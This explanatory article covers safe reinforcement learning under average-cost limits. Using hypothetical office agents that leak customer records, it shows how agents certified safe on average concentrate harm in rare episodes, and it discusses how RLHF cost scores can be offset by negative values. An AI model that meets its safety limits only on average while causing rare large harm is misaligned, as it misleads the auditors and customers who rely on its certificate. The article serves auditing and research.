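# Auditing agents whose safety limits hold only on average across episodes

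## What it means for an agent to be safe on average

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains agents to do a task well while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. An agent is a program that takes a series of actions without a person choosing each one, such as steering a robot through a warehouse or working through a company's mailbox. Most methods in the field limit the average harm over many runs, but not the harm in any single run. Even if a developer trains an agent correctly, tests it honestly and certifies it as safe on average, the agent may do far more harm in some runs than the certified figure.

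### Episodes, policies, rewards and costs

An *episode* is one complete run of an agent on one task, and a *transcript* is the record of that run. For example, an office agent's episode might begin with an instruction to send the March invoices and end when the agent reports that it has sent them.

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action in a given situation. The rule may involve chance, so the same agent in the same situation sometimes sends a file and sometimes asks first. Tasks and replies from the outside world also vary, so one policy produces a range of episodes, some harmless and some perhaps not. Customers encounter only individual episodes of the policy that developers train and certify.

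Each episode gets two separate scores. The *reward* measures how well the agent did the task, and the *cost* measures the harm it did along the way. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a collection of simulated robot tasks, came with an example that shows why the two should be separate. A self-driving car earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the developer fixes the fine before training and the fares are high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. With a separate cost, the developer picks an acceptable collision rate and raises the fine during training until the car meets that rate. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei that introduced Safety Gym, adds that nobody can work out beforehand which fine will produce which level of safety. A penalty that is too small teaches unsafe behaviour, and one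 that is too severe may stop the agent from learning anything.

The developer in this story picks a collision rate across many trips, which doesn't guarantee that a passenger will be safe on any particular trip.

### The average limit as a formula

The standard model for this kind of training is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action the agent takes in it, and "constrained" refers to the limit on cost. Without its technical notation, the training problem is:

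> maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

Reward and cost here are totals for a whole episode. E stands for the expected value, which is the average over every episode the policy could produce, weighted by each episode's probability. The developer wants the policy with the highest expected reward among those with an expected cost of at most d, a limit that a person has to choose. The condition E[cost] ≤ d is an *average limit*.

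The average limit is appealing partly because it is convenient. Costs add up over an episode in the same way as rewards, so a developer can combine the two into a single weighted score and use standard reinforcement learning methods. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways of writing a safety constraint and counts the average limit among the most popular. It also covers a stricter version, an *every-episode limit*, which requires the total cost of an episode to stay within the limit with probability 1.

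Researchers who work with average limits often acknowledge that single episodes can exceed them. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed a method that aims to respect the limit at every stage of learning. They tested it on a remote-controlled race car, with the energy lost in collisions as the cost. They write that their constraint is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d". (A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in an episode.) They also prove a safety theorem that holds "with high probability", where the probability refers to chance in the learning process. The theorem says that, with high probability, every policy the method selects has an *expected* cost within the limit, so a single run of the car can still exceed it.

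### Three agents with the same average

Suppose a company is choosing among three agents to handle its office correspondence, and the agents sometimes expose customer records to people who should not see them. The cost of an episode is the number of records the agent wrongly exposes, and the limit is an average of 1 record per episode.

| Agent | What it does | Expected cost per episode | Episodes with a leak, per 10,000 |
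|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Exposes 1 record every time | 1 × 1 = 1 | 10,000 |
| One-in-ten | Exposes 10 records in 10% of episodes, none in the rest | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | about 1,000 |
| One-in-a-thousand | Exposes 1,000 records in 0.1% of episodes, none in the rest | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 | about 10 |

All three agents pass, with an expected cost exactly at the limit. A certificate that reads "expected cost 1, limit 1" is true of each of them, so nobody could tell from it which agent the company had bought. The training procedure does not distinguish them either. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that a common method adjusts the penalty on cost during training, and that this adjustment depends only on the gap between the average cost and the limit, so two policies with the same average get the same correction, however different their episodes are.

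People who deal with the agents would have no trouble telling them apart. An auditor reading transcripts would find an exposed record in the first one from the steady agent and in roughly every tenth one from the one-in-ten agent. A hundred transcripts from the one-in-a-thousand agent would most likely show no exposed records. A customer's request to the steady agent will expose one record, while the same request to the one-in-a-thousand agent will almost certainly expose none but has a remote chance of exposing 1,000. A court would typically be looking at one episode, and a dispute over a single misdirected record has little in common with a dispute over a thousand people's records exposed at once.

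If harm adds up record by record, so that one leak of 1,000 records is as bad as 1,000 leaks of one record, then the three agents are equally harmful in the long run and the average is the right thing to limit. This argument is weaker when harm doesn't add up this way. A file of a thousand records may be worth stealing when a single record is not, and a company that can apologise to one customer a day may not survive a leak that affects a thousand at once. But some buyers would prefer a rare large leak, which they can investigate and insure against, to a small leak in every episode. The average limit treats all of these patterns as equal.

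Uneven patterns like this occur in trained agents as well as invented ones. Tetteh and Fleming tested several methods on simulated robots with a cost limit of 25 per episode. In one task, where the robot has to push an object among hazards, their own method had an average cost of 20, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 204. Since a tenth of 204 is about 20, nearly all of the cost came from those episodes, much as it does for the one-in-ten agent. However, the robot was close to useless at its task, and the results varied widely among the three copies the researchers trained, so it would be unwise to rely on this one case.

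A more capable agent shows the same pattern less severely. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a standard average-limit agent to drive a simulated car to a goal, again with a limit of 25. It did the task about as well as any version they compared, and its average cost was 19.2. But over 5,000 test episodes, it exceeded 25 in 29% of them, with an average cost of 48 in those episodes. The remaining episodes must have averaged about 7, which kept the overall average below the limit. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, call this weakness "expectation myopia". Training can encourage it, since even the best policy under an average limit may combine rare, very harmful behaviour with frequent over-caution.

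Tetteh and Fleming recommend reporting the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes alongside the overall average. The worst-tenth average is 1 for the steady agent and 10 for the one-in-ten agent. It is also 10 for the one-in-a-thousand agent, because the worst tenth of its episodes contains one leak of 1,000 records for every 99 episodes with no leak. The extra figure is useful because it distinguishes both uneven agents from the steady one, but it does not distinguish them from each other.

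### Over-limit episodes and broken limits

"Violation" can refer to two different events, and audits go wrong when they confuse them. An *over-limit episode* is one whose cost exceeds the limit set for the average. A *broken average limit* means that the policy's expected cost exceeds that limit. For example, Moghimi and Ávila Pires use "probability of budget violation" to mean the share of episodes with a cost above 25, but the agent with 29% of such episodes satisfied its average limit.

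None of the three agents in the office example breaks the average limit. The steady agent never has an over-limit episode, since 1 does not exceed 1. The one-in-ten agent has one in every ten episodes, and the one-in-a-thousand agent has one in every thousand.

An agent that stays within a limit in every episode also stays within it on average. So if the average exceeds the limit, some episodes must exceed it too. However, a single episode over the limit doesn't show whether the average is also over it.

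A bad test result does not show whether an agent is safe on average either, because the expected cost is a property of the policy and a test can only estimate it. If an auditor runs the one-in-a-thousand agent 100 times, about nine times in ten there will be no leak and the test average will be 0. Otherwise there will usually be a single leak, and the test average will be 10, ten times the limit. The test average can never be 1, the true expected cost. An auditor who equated the two would wrongly conclude either that this agent never leaks or that it far exceeds the limit.

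The same gap exists within a single episode. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. The office agent, for example, might send one email with the wrong attachment in an otherwise careful day's work.

### Four questions for an auditor

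An auditor who receives a claim that an agent is safe on average has four things to find out.

1. *What does the claim promise?* It may be an average limit, an every-episode limit, or a *chance limit*, which caps the share of episodes above a stated cost. The choice changes who passes. Under a rule that no more than 1% of episodes may expose more than 1 record, the steady and one-in-a-thousand agents pass and the one-in-ten agent fails. Under an every-episode limit of 1 record, only the steady agent passes.

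2. *Over what does it average?* Every expected value presupposes some population of situations, the *reference distribution*. Suppose the one-in-a-thousand agent leaks whenever someone asks it to export a customer list, and such requests made up 0.1% of the situations behind the certificate. In a department where they make up 10%, the same agent with the same policy exposes 100 records per episode on average.

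3. *How much evidence does the claim need?* Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires ran theirs for 1,000. Either number would give a fair picture of the one-in-ten agent. For the one-in-a-thousand agent, even 1,000 episodes would contain no leak at all more than a third of the time, so the number an auditor needs depends on how rare the harm is.

4. *What does one bad episode mean?* Suppose a transcript turns up in which the agent exposed ten records. If the company bought the one-in-ten agent, that is ordinary behaviour within the certified average, and the company should expect to see it again in about ten episodes' time. If it bought the steady agent, the transcript shows that the agent does not behave as its maker described.

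## Why the best policy under an average limit exceeds it in some episodes

The policy with the highest reward under an average limit often concentrates the permitted harm in a few episodes. An agent that leaks ten records in one episode out of ten can therefore be the result of successful training, even though it may look like a training failure.

### Three ways of working through an episode

Suppose the office agent has three modes. In careful mode, it checks every recipient before sending and exposes no records. In steady mode, it skips some checks and exposes 1 record. In fast mode, it skips every check, handles far more correspondence, and exposes 10 records.

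| Mode | Reward | Cost | Reward gained per exposed record, compared with careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 0 | – |
| Steady | 6.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Fast | 10 | 10 | 0.4 |

The limit is again an average of 1 record per episode. An agent that always works fast breaks it. An agent that always works steadily sits exactly at the limit and earns 6.3. But the agent may also change modes from one episode to the next. If it works fast in a share p of episodes and carefully in the rest, then:

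> expected reward = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p
>
> expected cost = 10p

The limit allows p to go up to 0.1, where the expected reward is 6.4. So the one-in-ten agent, which works fast 10% of the time and carefully 90% of the time, has a higher expected reward than an agent that always works steadily.

The limit allows an average of one exposed record per episode, so the agent can expose none in some episodes and more in others. As the last column of the table shows, each exposed record adds 0.3 to the reward in steady mode and 0.4 in fast mode, so the agent does best by using the whole allowance on fast episodes. Under a limit of 1 record in every episode, the best choice would be steady mode, with a reward of 6.3. The company therefore accepts ten-record leaks for an improvement of less than 2%.

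Each mode is a point on a graph with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. Careful mode is at (0, 6) and fast mode is at (10, 10). Mixtures of the two fill the straight line between them, reward = 6 + 0.4 × cost. At a cost of 1, the line gives a reward of 6.4, and steady mode is just below it at 6.3. If steady mode earned 6.5, it would be above the line, and the best policy would use it in every episode.

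Mixing careful and careless episodes therefore earns more than being equally careful in every episode when a little carelessness earns less than its proportional share of what full carelessness earns. That seems plausible for all-or-nothing shortcuts such as skipping an approval step, because half-skipping the step saves almost no time. It is less plausible when the first bit of haste saves the most time and each further bit saves less. In that case the even policy earns more, and the agent has no such reason to exceed the average limit in some episodes.

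### Putting a price on each exposed record

Most training methods reach the same answer in a different way. They give cost a weight, called the *multiplier*, and have the agent maximise reward − (multiplier × cost) with no separate limit.

| Price per record | Careful | Steady | Fast | Best mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 6.0 | 7 | Fast |
| 0.4 | 6 | 5.9 | 6 | Careful and fast tie |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.8 | 5 | Careful |

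Steady mode is never the best choice, whatever the penalty. It beats careful mode only when the penalty is below 0.3, and fast mode is well ahead of both there. At a penalty of 0.4, careful mode, fast mode and every mixture of the two score 6, so the penalty alone doesn't determine how often the agent should work fast, and the limit sets that at 10%.

The penalty of 0.4 per unit of cost also gives a short proof that 6.4 is the highest expected reward possible under the limit. With this penalty, no mode scores more than 6, so the reward in every mode is at most 6 + 0.4 × cost. This bound also holds on average, so a policy with an expected cost of at most 1 has an expected reward of at most 6.4, which the mixture achieves.

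Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved a general version of this for a process that runs indefinitely with a limit on its long-run average cost. They call a policy "simple" if it always takes the same action in the same situation. As the price rises, the cost of the best simple policy never rises, but it may fall in jumps. If a jump crosses the limit, two simple policies tie at that price, one with a cost above the limit and one with a cost below it. The agent can then toss a biased coin at each step to choose between them, with the bias set so that the average cost equals the limit. Beutler and Ross showed that no other policy does better, even one that takes account of the full history. If each office episode counts as one step, the jump comes at a price of 0.4, where the cost of the best mode drops from 10 to 0, crossing the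 limit of 1.

Sometimes no coin is necessary. If the limit were 10 records, the agent could always work fast. If it were 0, only careful mode would comply. A simple policy is also optimal by itself if it is the best at some price and its cost equals the limit, as steady mode would be with a reward of 6.5. But with that reward and a limit of 2, the best policy would again be a mixture, with fast mode in one episode out of nine and steady mode in the other eight.

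### The general case as a linear program

The three modes treat a whole episode as a single choice, whereas a real episode contains many. The standard way to handle this is the *occupancy measure*, which lists, for every situation s and action a, the expected number of times per episode that the agent is in s and takes a. If x(s,a) stands for that number, r(s,a) for the reward and c(s,a) for the cost, the training problem becomes:

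> maximise Σ x(s,a) · r(s,a) subject to Σ x(s,a) · c(s,a) ≤ d

The numbers x(s,a) can't be negative, and the agent must act in each situation as often as it starts or arrives there. These conditions are all linear, so the whole problem is a linear program. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) describe this equivalence as well known.

If a linear program like this one has a solution, it has one at a corner of the region of allowed choices. Before the limit applies, the corners are simple policies. The limit cuts through the region, and each new corner lies on an edge between two old ones, so it is a mixture of two simple policies. In the office example, the region starts as a triangle with careful, steady and fast at its corners. The limit cuts off the fast corner, which leaves corners at careful (worth 6), steady (6.3) and the mixture of 10% fast and 90% careful (6.4).

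The occupancy measure doesn't record which costs occur in the same episode. If the agent skips a certain check once per episode on average, x(s,a) is 1 whether it skips the check once in every episode or ten times in every tenth episode. Solving the program more exactly won't distinguish these cases, because its variables are only averages across episodes.

Two classic results bound how much randomness an optimal policy needs. Ross (1989) proved in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* that with K limits on long-run average costs, the agent needs to randomise in at most K situations. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) proved a similar bound in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* for problems where later rewards count for less. With M limits, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomness would.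 They also found optimal policies that stop randomising after a certain step.

Sun and Pappas (2026) use a counting argument of this kind in *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*. They schedule transmissions from K sensors, with a budget for each sensor and another for the whole network. The K + 1 limits are not independent, because the network's total is the sum of the sensors' transmissions, so a mixture of K + 1 non-random components is enough, instead of the usual K + 2. In numerical tests, they also found a budget at which the best schedule had to randomise.

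The bounds describe the least randomness that an optimal policy needs. For an auditor, this means that an agent with one harm limit could be entirely predictable except at a single decision, and all of its over-limit episodes could result from that decision. Trained neural networks, however, usually randomise far more widely than this.

### One toss per episode or one toss per email

Beutler and Ross's policy randomises at every step, whereas other authors use policies that randomise once, at the start of an episode. Both kinds of policy can have the same average. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, study when a policy that randomises as it goes can be "split", meaning that its occupancy measure is a weighted average of those of simpler policies. Two policies with the same occupancy measure can still produce very different episodes.

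In a variation on the office example, an episode consists of ten emails. The agent handles each email either carefully, which earns a reward of 0.6, or fast, which earns 1 but exposes one record. Handling all ten fast earns 10 and exposes 10 records, just as fast mode does in the original example.

| How the agent decides | Expected reward | Expected cost | Episodes with more than 1 exposed record |
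|---|---|---|---|
| One toss per episode: all ten emails fast with probability 0.1 | 6.4 | 1 | 10%, always with 10 records |
| One toss per email: fast with probability 0.1 | 6.4 | 1 | 26%, seldom with more than 3 records |
| No toss: exactly one email in every ten fast | 6.4 | 1 | None |

The agent with no toss never exceeds the limit and earns as much as the others, so an even policy loses no reward here. In the original example, steady mode earned 0.1 less than the best policy. All three agents still meet the average limit, and training may produce any of them.

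A policy that doesn't randomize can still be uneven across episodes. Ross proved that for a single limit, a non-random "round-robin" policy, which takes its options in turn, is also optimal. In the three-mode example, such an agent might work carefully for nine episodes and fast in the tenth, leaking ten records as often as the one-in-ten agent does.

### When the best policy looks wrong halfway through

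In sequential decision problems without limits, a policy that is best from the start is also best from every later situation it leads to, a property known as *Bellman's principle*. According to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a single non-random policy can be best from all starting points. In *On constrained Markov decision processes*, Haviv (1996) showed with an example that Bellman's principle can fail under limits on expected values. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) set out this example in full in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*.

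A process begins at a point x. Whatever the agent does, the process moves half the time into a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a point y, where the agent can take action a or b. Action a earns $10 per step and leads to bad states 5% of the time, while b earns $20 and leads to them 10% of the time. The limit on the expected share of time in bad states is 12.5%.

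> with a: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%
>
> with b: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%

Only action a complies when the limit is applied from x. But an agent that has reached y has already avoided the worst region. If it started at y with the same limit, action b would comply comfortably and yield twice the reward. The policy that is optimal from x therefore looks needlessly cautious to anyone who watches only from y onwards, because it gives up reward at y to offset harm in a branch that the agent is no longer in.

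Chong and colleagues replied that Bellman's principle still holds if the limit changes along the way. The bad region exceeds the limit by 7.5 percentage points and is as likely as y, so the agent must stay 7.5 points below the limit at y. This lowers the limit at y to 5%, which only action a meets. They suspected this would not satisfy Haviv, since one could object that the limit at y shouldn't depend on what happened earlier.

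They then gave an example, "Squander or save", in which the same averaging makes the limit too lax. Someone wants to be broke at most 30% of the time, on average, and has a small chance of winning the lottery. If they live prudently and don't win, they are broke less than 30% of the time. If the chance of winning is less than 1 in 11, the best policy after a win is to squander the money, because a win this rare barely affects the average.

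The one-in-a-thousand agent can be optimal for the same reason. Suppose rushing earns nothing extra on ordinary requests, but one request in a thousand involves a list of 1,000 customers, and skipping the check on that request earns slightly more reward. Exposing the list every time just fits within the average limit, so the best policy does it. Any gain is enough because nothing else uses the budget. If fast mode were available on ordinary requests and drew on the same budget, exposing the list would have to earn over 400 more than careful work to be worthwhile. An average limit therefore doesn't guarantee safety in rare situations where an agent has little to gain from harm.

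Haviv proposed that the limit hold with probability 1 on each *sample path*, meaning each course that the process could take. That rules out squandering the lottery money. In Haviv's example, though, it rules out every policy, because half of all paths end in the 20% region regardless of what the agent does. Chong and colleagues suggested applying limits only to the consequences of decisions that the agent controls. Action b is then correct from both x and y.

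In *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning for safety-constrained Markov decision process*, Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023) recast the example as a machine that must reach a target without entering an unsafe area. They also objected to a safety guarantee that shifts with past outcomes. Their method sets a separate penalty for risk in each situation, and it chooses action b from both points. This restores consistency, but by their own calculation b carries a 15% risk from the start, which exceeds the 12.5% limit.

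In this literature, a "sample path" is usually one endless run, and a sample-path limit applies to its long-run average. If the run is a series of office episodes, the one-in-ten agent's average settles at 1 with probability 1, so the agent meets the limit even though it repeatedly leaks ten records in an episode. A sample-path limit amounts to an every-episode limit only when a path is a single episode, so an auditor who reads that a limit "holds on every path" needs to know how long a path is. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, showed that sample-path and average limits are equivalent in some classes of problem but admit different policies in many others. In *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991), they added that if any policy can meet a sample-path limit, there is a nearly optimal one whose rule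 stays the same over time.

### The cave rover

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that is not cautious enough, whereas the agent in Haviv's example is too cautious. A rover has to cross a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky. Rocks damage the wheels at a cost of 10, and the limit on expected cost is 5. The rover's sensor identifies the terrain correctly 80% of the time.

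Half of the runs produce a reading of "rocky". The rover should then believe that A is rocky with probability 0.8, which makes the expected cost of entering it 8. The other half produce a reading of "clear", and the expected cost of entering is 2. Averaged from the start, a rover that enters A every time has an expected cost of

> 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5

and so it complies. In the worked version of the problem, this policy earns an expected reward of 12. Committing to tunnel B at the outset also has an expected cost of 5 and earns 10. Turning to B only after a bad reading earns less than 12 as well. The optimal policy therefore sends the rover into A even when its sensor says "rocky", at an expected cost of 8 against a limit of 5, although B is open and would keep it within the limit.

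Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". The term refers to exceeding the limit despite having evidence that this is about to happen and a compliant alternative. A rover without a sensor that entered A would hit rocks just as often, but one could put that down to bad luck. The rover in the example has both the evidence and the alternative, and the optimal policy still takes it into the rocks because the clear runs keep the average within the limit.

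This policy is deterministic. It enters tunnel A every time, and all the randomness comes from the cave and the sensor. Banning randomness from the agent will not fix the problem, as Ho and colleagues point out; they trace it to the way the limit is written, not to any algorithm. The office agent could also behave this way without randomness. For example, it might work fast whenever a customer's account number ends in 7 and carefully otherwise. Each customer would be treated consistently, but a tenth of them would have their records exposed every time.

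Replanning partway through doesn't fix the problem with the average limit either. A rover that replans after a "rocky" reading, with the limit of 5 still in force, chooses B. But it loses so much reward on the detour that it would have done better to commit to B from the start. In tests of this example, a planner that replanned at every step earned 6.12 on average.

To see how common the behaviour is, Ho and colleagues ran several planning methods on six small simulated problems. They counted a violation whenever the expected cost of a run so far, given what the agent had observed, exceeded the limit. One established method for average limits had violations in 36% to 75% of runs, depending on the problem, even though its average cost stayed close to the limit or below it. In a larger version of the cave, it entered the risky tunnel 51% of the time after seeing that the tunnel was rocky. Their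 own method, which applies the limit again at each later point in the run, had no violations. They built some of these problems to bring out the effect, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it occurs elsewhere. But the violations also appeared in standard test problems adapted from earlier work.

### How training produces the pattern

The mixture above comes from solving the problem exactly, but common training methods reach it by trial and error, as in the office example. A *Lagrangian* or *primal-dual* method alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty weight and adjusting that weight according to how far the policy's average is above or below the limit.

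Suppose the price starts at 0.395, rises by 0.01 for each record over the limit, and falls by 0.01 for each record under it. Fast mode is best at 0.395, so the agent works fast and exposes 10 records, 9 over the limit. This raises the price to 0.485, where careful mode is best. The agent then exposes no records, 1 under the limit, so the price falls by 0.01 per round. After nine careful rounds it is back at 0.395, and the agent works fast again. This cycle repeats throughout training, so one round in ten is fast. The average reward is 6.4, and the agent exposes an average of 1 record per round, which meets the limit, although no single round exposes exactly 1.

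The traditional guarantees apply to a mixture of all the policies from training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, call such mixtures impractical because the developer must store every past policy and pick among them at random. They add that the limit holds only on average over the random pick, and that any one stored policy may break it badly.

The algorithm in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) returns the average of its past policies. Running this mixture means drawing one policy and then following it, and *Double Duality* (2024) gives the same definition. If the office agent draws a new policy for each episode, it is the one-in-ten agent. If the developer draws only once for each customer, nine companies out of ten receive an agent that never leaks, and the tenth receives one that exposes ten records in every episode. The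 average across companies is still one exposed record per episode.

Averaging the policies into a single policy is not a safe way to avoid this. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) explains that the results of an averaged policy are not, in general, the average of the individual policies' results, so the guarantee doesn't carry over.

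Most practitioners release the last policy. In the office example, that policy is careful or fast, depending on when training stopped, and is never the optimal mixture. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that this swinging between policies during training keeps individual policies from even roughly meeting the limit, while their errors cancel out in the average. In the experiments of *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), the last policy from a standard method broke its limit. A training log with an average cost at the limit is therefore poor evidence about the released policy.

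Better tuning doesn't always solve this. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two areas and as much of the rest as possible in a third area between them. The robot can meet the requirement by choosing evenly at random between the moves open to it. Yet no fixed set of penalty weights ensures that training will find this policy, and methods that adjust the weights may not settle on it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the weights after deployment, so that the robot goes on switching between policies. They prove that its long-run averages then meet the requirements with probability 1. This suits a patrolling robot, but it would have the office agent follow every nine careful episodes with a fast one, indefinitely.

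Newer methods aim to make the last policy produced by training trustworthy. Lu and colleagues add a small bonus for randomness during training, so the policy shifts gradually as the penalty on cost changes instead of jumping between extremes. On a simple test problem with two actions, an established method kept oscillating, while one of theirs settled at the best reward with no violation of the limit. The developer gets a single policy to release with a guarantee, but the guarantee still covers only expected cost, and the optimal policy it approximates is generally still random. Trained this way on the three modes, the office agent would settle close to 10% fast and 90% careful, and its customers would see the same ten-record leaks as before.

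## Establishing what is promised and what it averages over

"Safe", "compliant" and "within budget" can each refer to several different limits, and an episode that breaks one may be irrelevant to another. Before reading any transcripts, an auditor has to write the claim as a formula and, if the formula contains an expected value, find out what it averages over.

### Five kinds of limit

For an auditor, the seven formulations in the survey by Wachi and colleagues reduce to five. Some limit an expected value, while others hold with a stated probability, and each applies either to a whole episode or to every step in it. "Almost sure" means "with probability 1". In the table, an office episode is ten emails, and each email is one step. The last column is for a case where an auditor finds a transcript in which every email exposed one record, ten in all.

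| Kind of limit | Example for the office agent | After this transcript, the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total (average limit) | An episode exposes 1 record or fewer on average | can still be true |
| Chance | At most 1% of episodes expose more than 1 record | can still be true |
| Expected per step | Each of the ten emails exposes 0.1 records or fewer on average | can still be true |
| Almost sure total (every-episode limit) | No episode exposes more than 1 record | is false |
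| Almost sure per step | No email exposes more than 1 record | can still be true |

An auditor can call the claim false only if it covers the episode. The claimed probability of 1 is over the reference distribution, so a developer may reply that the request in the transcript lay outside that distribution. If so, the episode doesn't refute the claim, but the auditor has learned that the claim doesn't apply to requests of this kind.

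An every-episode limit of 1 record implies an average limit of 1 and a chance limit at any percentage, but neither of those implies the every-episode limit. The one-in-ten agent meets the average limit even though each of its leaks exposes ten records. A chance limit doesn't cap how many records the worst episodes expose. If the one-in-a-thousand agent exposed a million records per leak, it would still meet the 1% chance limit while averaging 1,000 records per episode. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) choose not to train language models with chance limits because violations can be arbitrarily large as long as they are rare.

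A limit on each step is different from a limit on the episode's total. If the expected cost of each of ten emails is at most 0.1, the expected total is at most 1. But an agent could meet that limit on the total and still break the limit on each email, for example with an expected cost of 0 for the first nine emails and 1 for the last. An almost sure limit of 1 record per email still allows up to ten records per episode.

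Wachi and colleagues show that a per-step limit can be exactly as strict as an every-episode limit, but each step's threshold has to equal what remains of the episode's allowance. If the allowance is 1 record and the third email exposes one, the threshold for the remaining seven emails falls to 0. An auditor who reads that a limit holds "at every step" should therefore ask whether the threshold is fixed or shrinks as the agent uses up the allowance.

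The formulas in the survey also contain a discount factor, which makes later costs count less. With a factor of 0.9 per email, a record exposed by the tenth email counts as 0.39 of a record, and the ten exposures in the transcript count as 6.5. A limit on discounted cost is therefore looser than the same limit on the actual number of records, especially in long episodes.

Training an agent under a limit does not prove that it meets the limit. Wachi and colleagues record whether each method has a theoretical guarantee of safety during training or after it. They list neither guarantee for constrained policy optimisation and PPO-Lagrangian, two well-known methods for average limits.

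### How many costly episodes an average allows

An average limit does restrict single episodes, provided that costs are never negative. The restriction is *Markov's inequality*:

> P(cost ≥ a) ≤ E[cost] / a

If a share p of episodes each expose at least a records, those episodes alone contribute at least p × a to the average. The other episodes can't offset this, because no episode can expose fewer than 0 records. So if the average is 1 record, at most 10% of episodes can expose 10 or more, and at most 0.1% can expose 1,000 or more. The one-in-ten agent reaches the first bound exactly and the one-in-a-thousand agent reaches the second, so the average alone can't give a tighter bound.

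Markov's inequality gives only a weak bound on how often costs slightly exceed the limit. An agent that exposes 2 records in half its episodes and none in the rest has an average of 1. If the cost can take any value, as collision energy can, an agent could have a cost of 1.01 in 99% of its episodes and still average just under 1. Trained agents may do much better than the bound. The simulated driver of Moghimi and Ávila Pires had an average cost of 19.2. Under Markov's inequality, its cost could have reached 25 in up to 77% of episodes, but it exceeded 25 in only 29%.

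A developer can use the inequality to obtain a chance limit from an average limit. Keeping the average at 0.1 records per episode guarantees that at most 1% of episodes expose 10 records or more. Wachi and colleagues describe the same step for unsafe states, because chance limits are hard to train for directly. If an agent enters unsafe states 0.01 times per episode on average, at most 1% of its episodes can include such a visit. The average limit is stricter than the chance limit it guarantees. An agent that makes five unsafe visits in 0.5% of its episodes, and none in the rest, meets the chance limit but fails the average limit, because its average is 0.025.

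When costs can't be negative, a limit of zero on the average cost is also a limit of zero on every episode, because the average can be 0 only if the share of episodes with any cost is 0.

### Safety compensation

Markov's inequality fails when costs can be negative. Suppose the company scores each careful episode at −1 instead of 0, to reward the agent for checking recipients. If the agent leaks ten records in a share x of its episodes, its average cost is 10x − (1 − x), which stays within the limit of 1 until x reaches 18%. If each careful episode scored −10, the agent could leak ten records in 55% of its episodes and stay within the limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of offsetting "safety compensation".

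Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, collects people's judgements of a model's responses, fits a scoring model to those judgements, and trains the language model to earn high scores. An episode here is one prompt and one response. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) split the scoring between a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. They asked crowdworkers to label a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and to rank pairs of responses by harmfulness. The cost model learned from both the labels and the rankings to give harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

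Dai and colleagues first aimed for a limit that holds in every episode, with a cost of at most 0 for every response to every prompt. They then limited the expected cost instead, because it is difficult to guarantee that all possible responses are safe with reinforcement learning. The cost can be negative, and they also added an adjustable margin to its average.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two prompts, whose responses have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model is "expected safe" even though the second response is harmful. They call a model "critically safe" only if none of its responses has a cost above 0.

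Shifting the scale makes Markov's inequality applicable, but the bound weakens as the lowest possible score falls. *MultiRisk* (2025) subtracts the lowest possible value from each score, so that no score is negative. If no response can score below −10, the costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 15, and the limit of 0 becomes 10. By Markov's inequality, at most 10/15 of responses, or two thirds, can then have an original cost of 5 or more. If scores could go down to −100, the bound would be about 95%.

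Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, instead replaces every negative cost with 0 before averaging. The two prompts then have costs of 0 and 5, the average is 2.5, and the model fails. Because the new costs can't be negative, their average can meet the limit of 0 only if every response is safe. In practice, training only approaches this. The method penalises unsafe responses and trains safe ones only to be more helpful.

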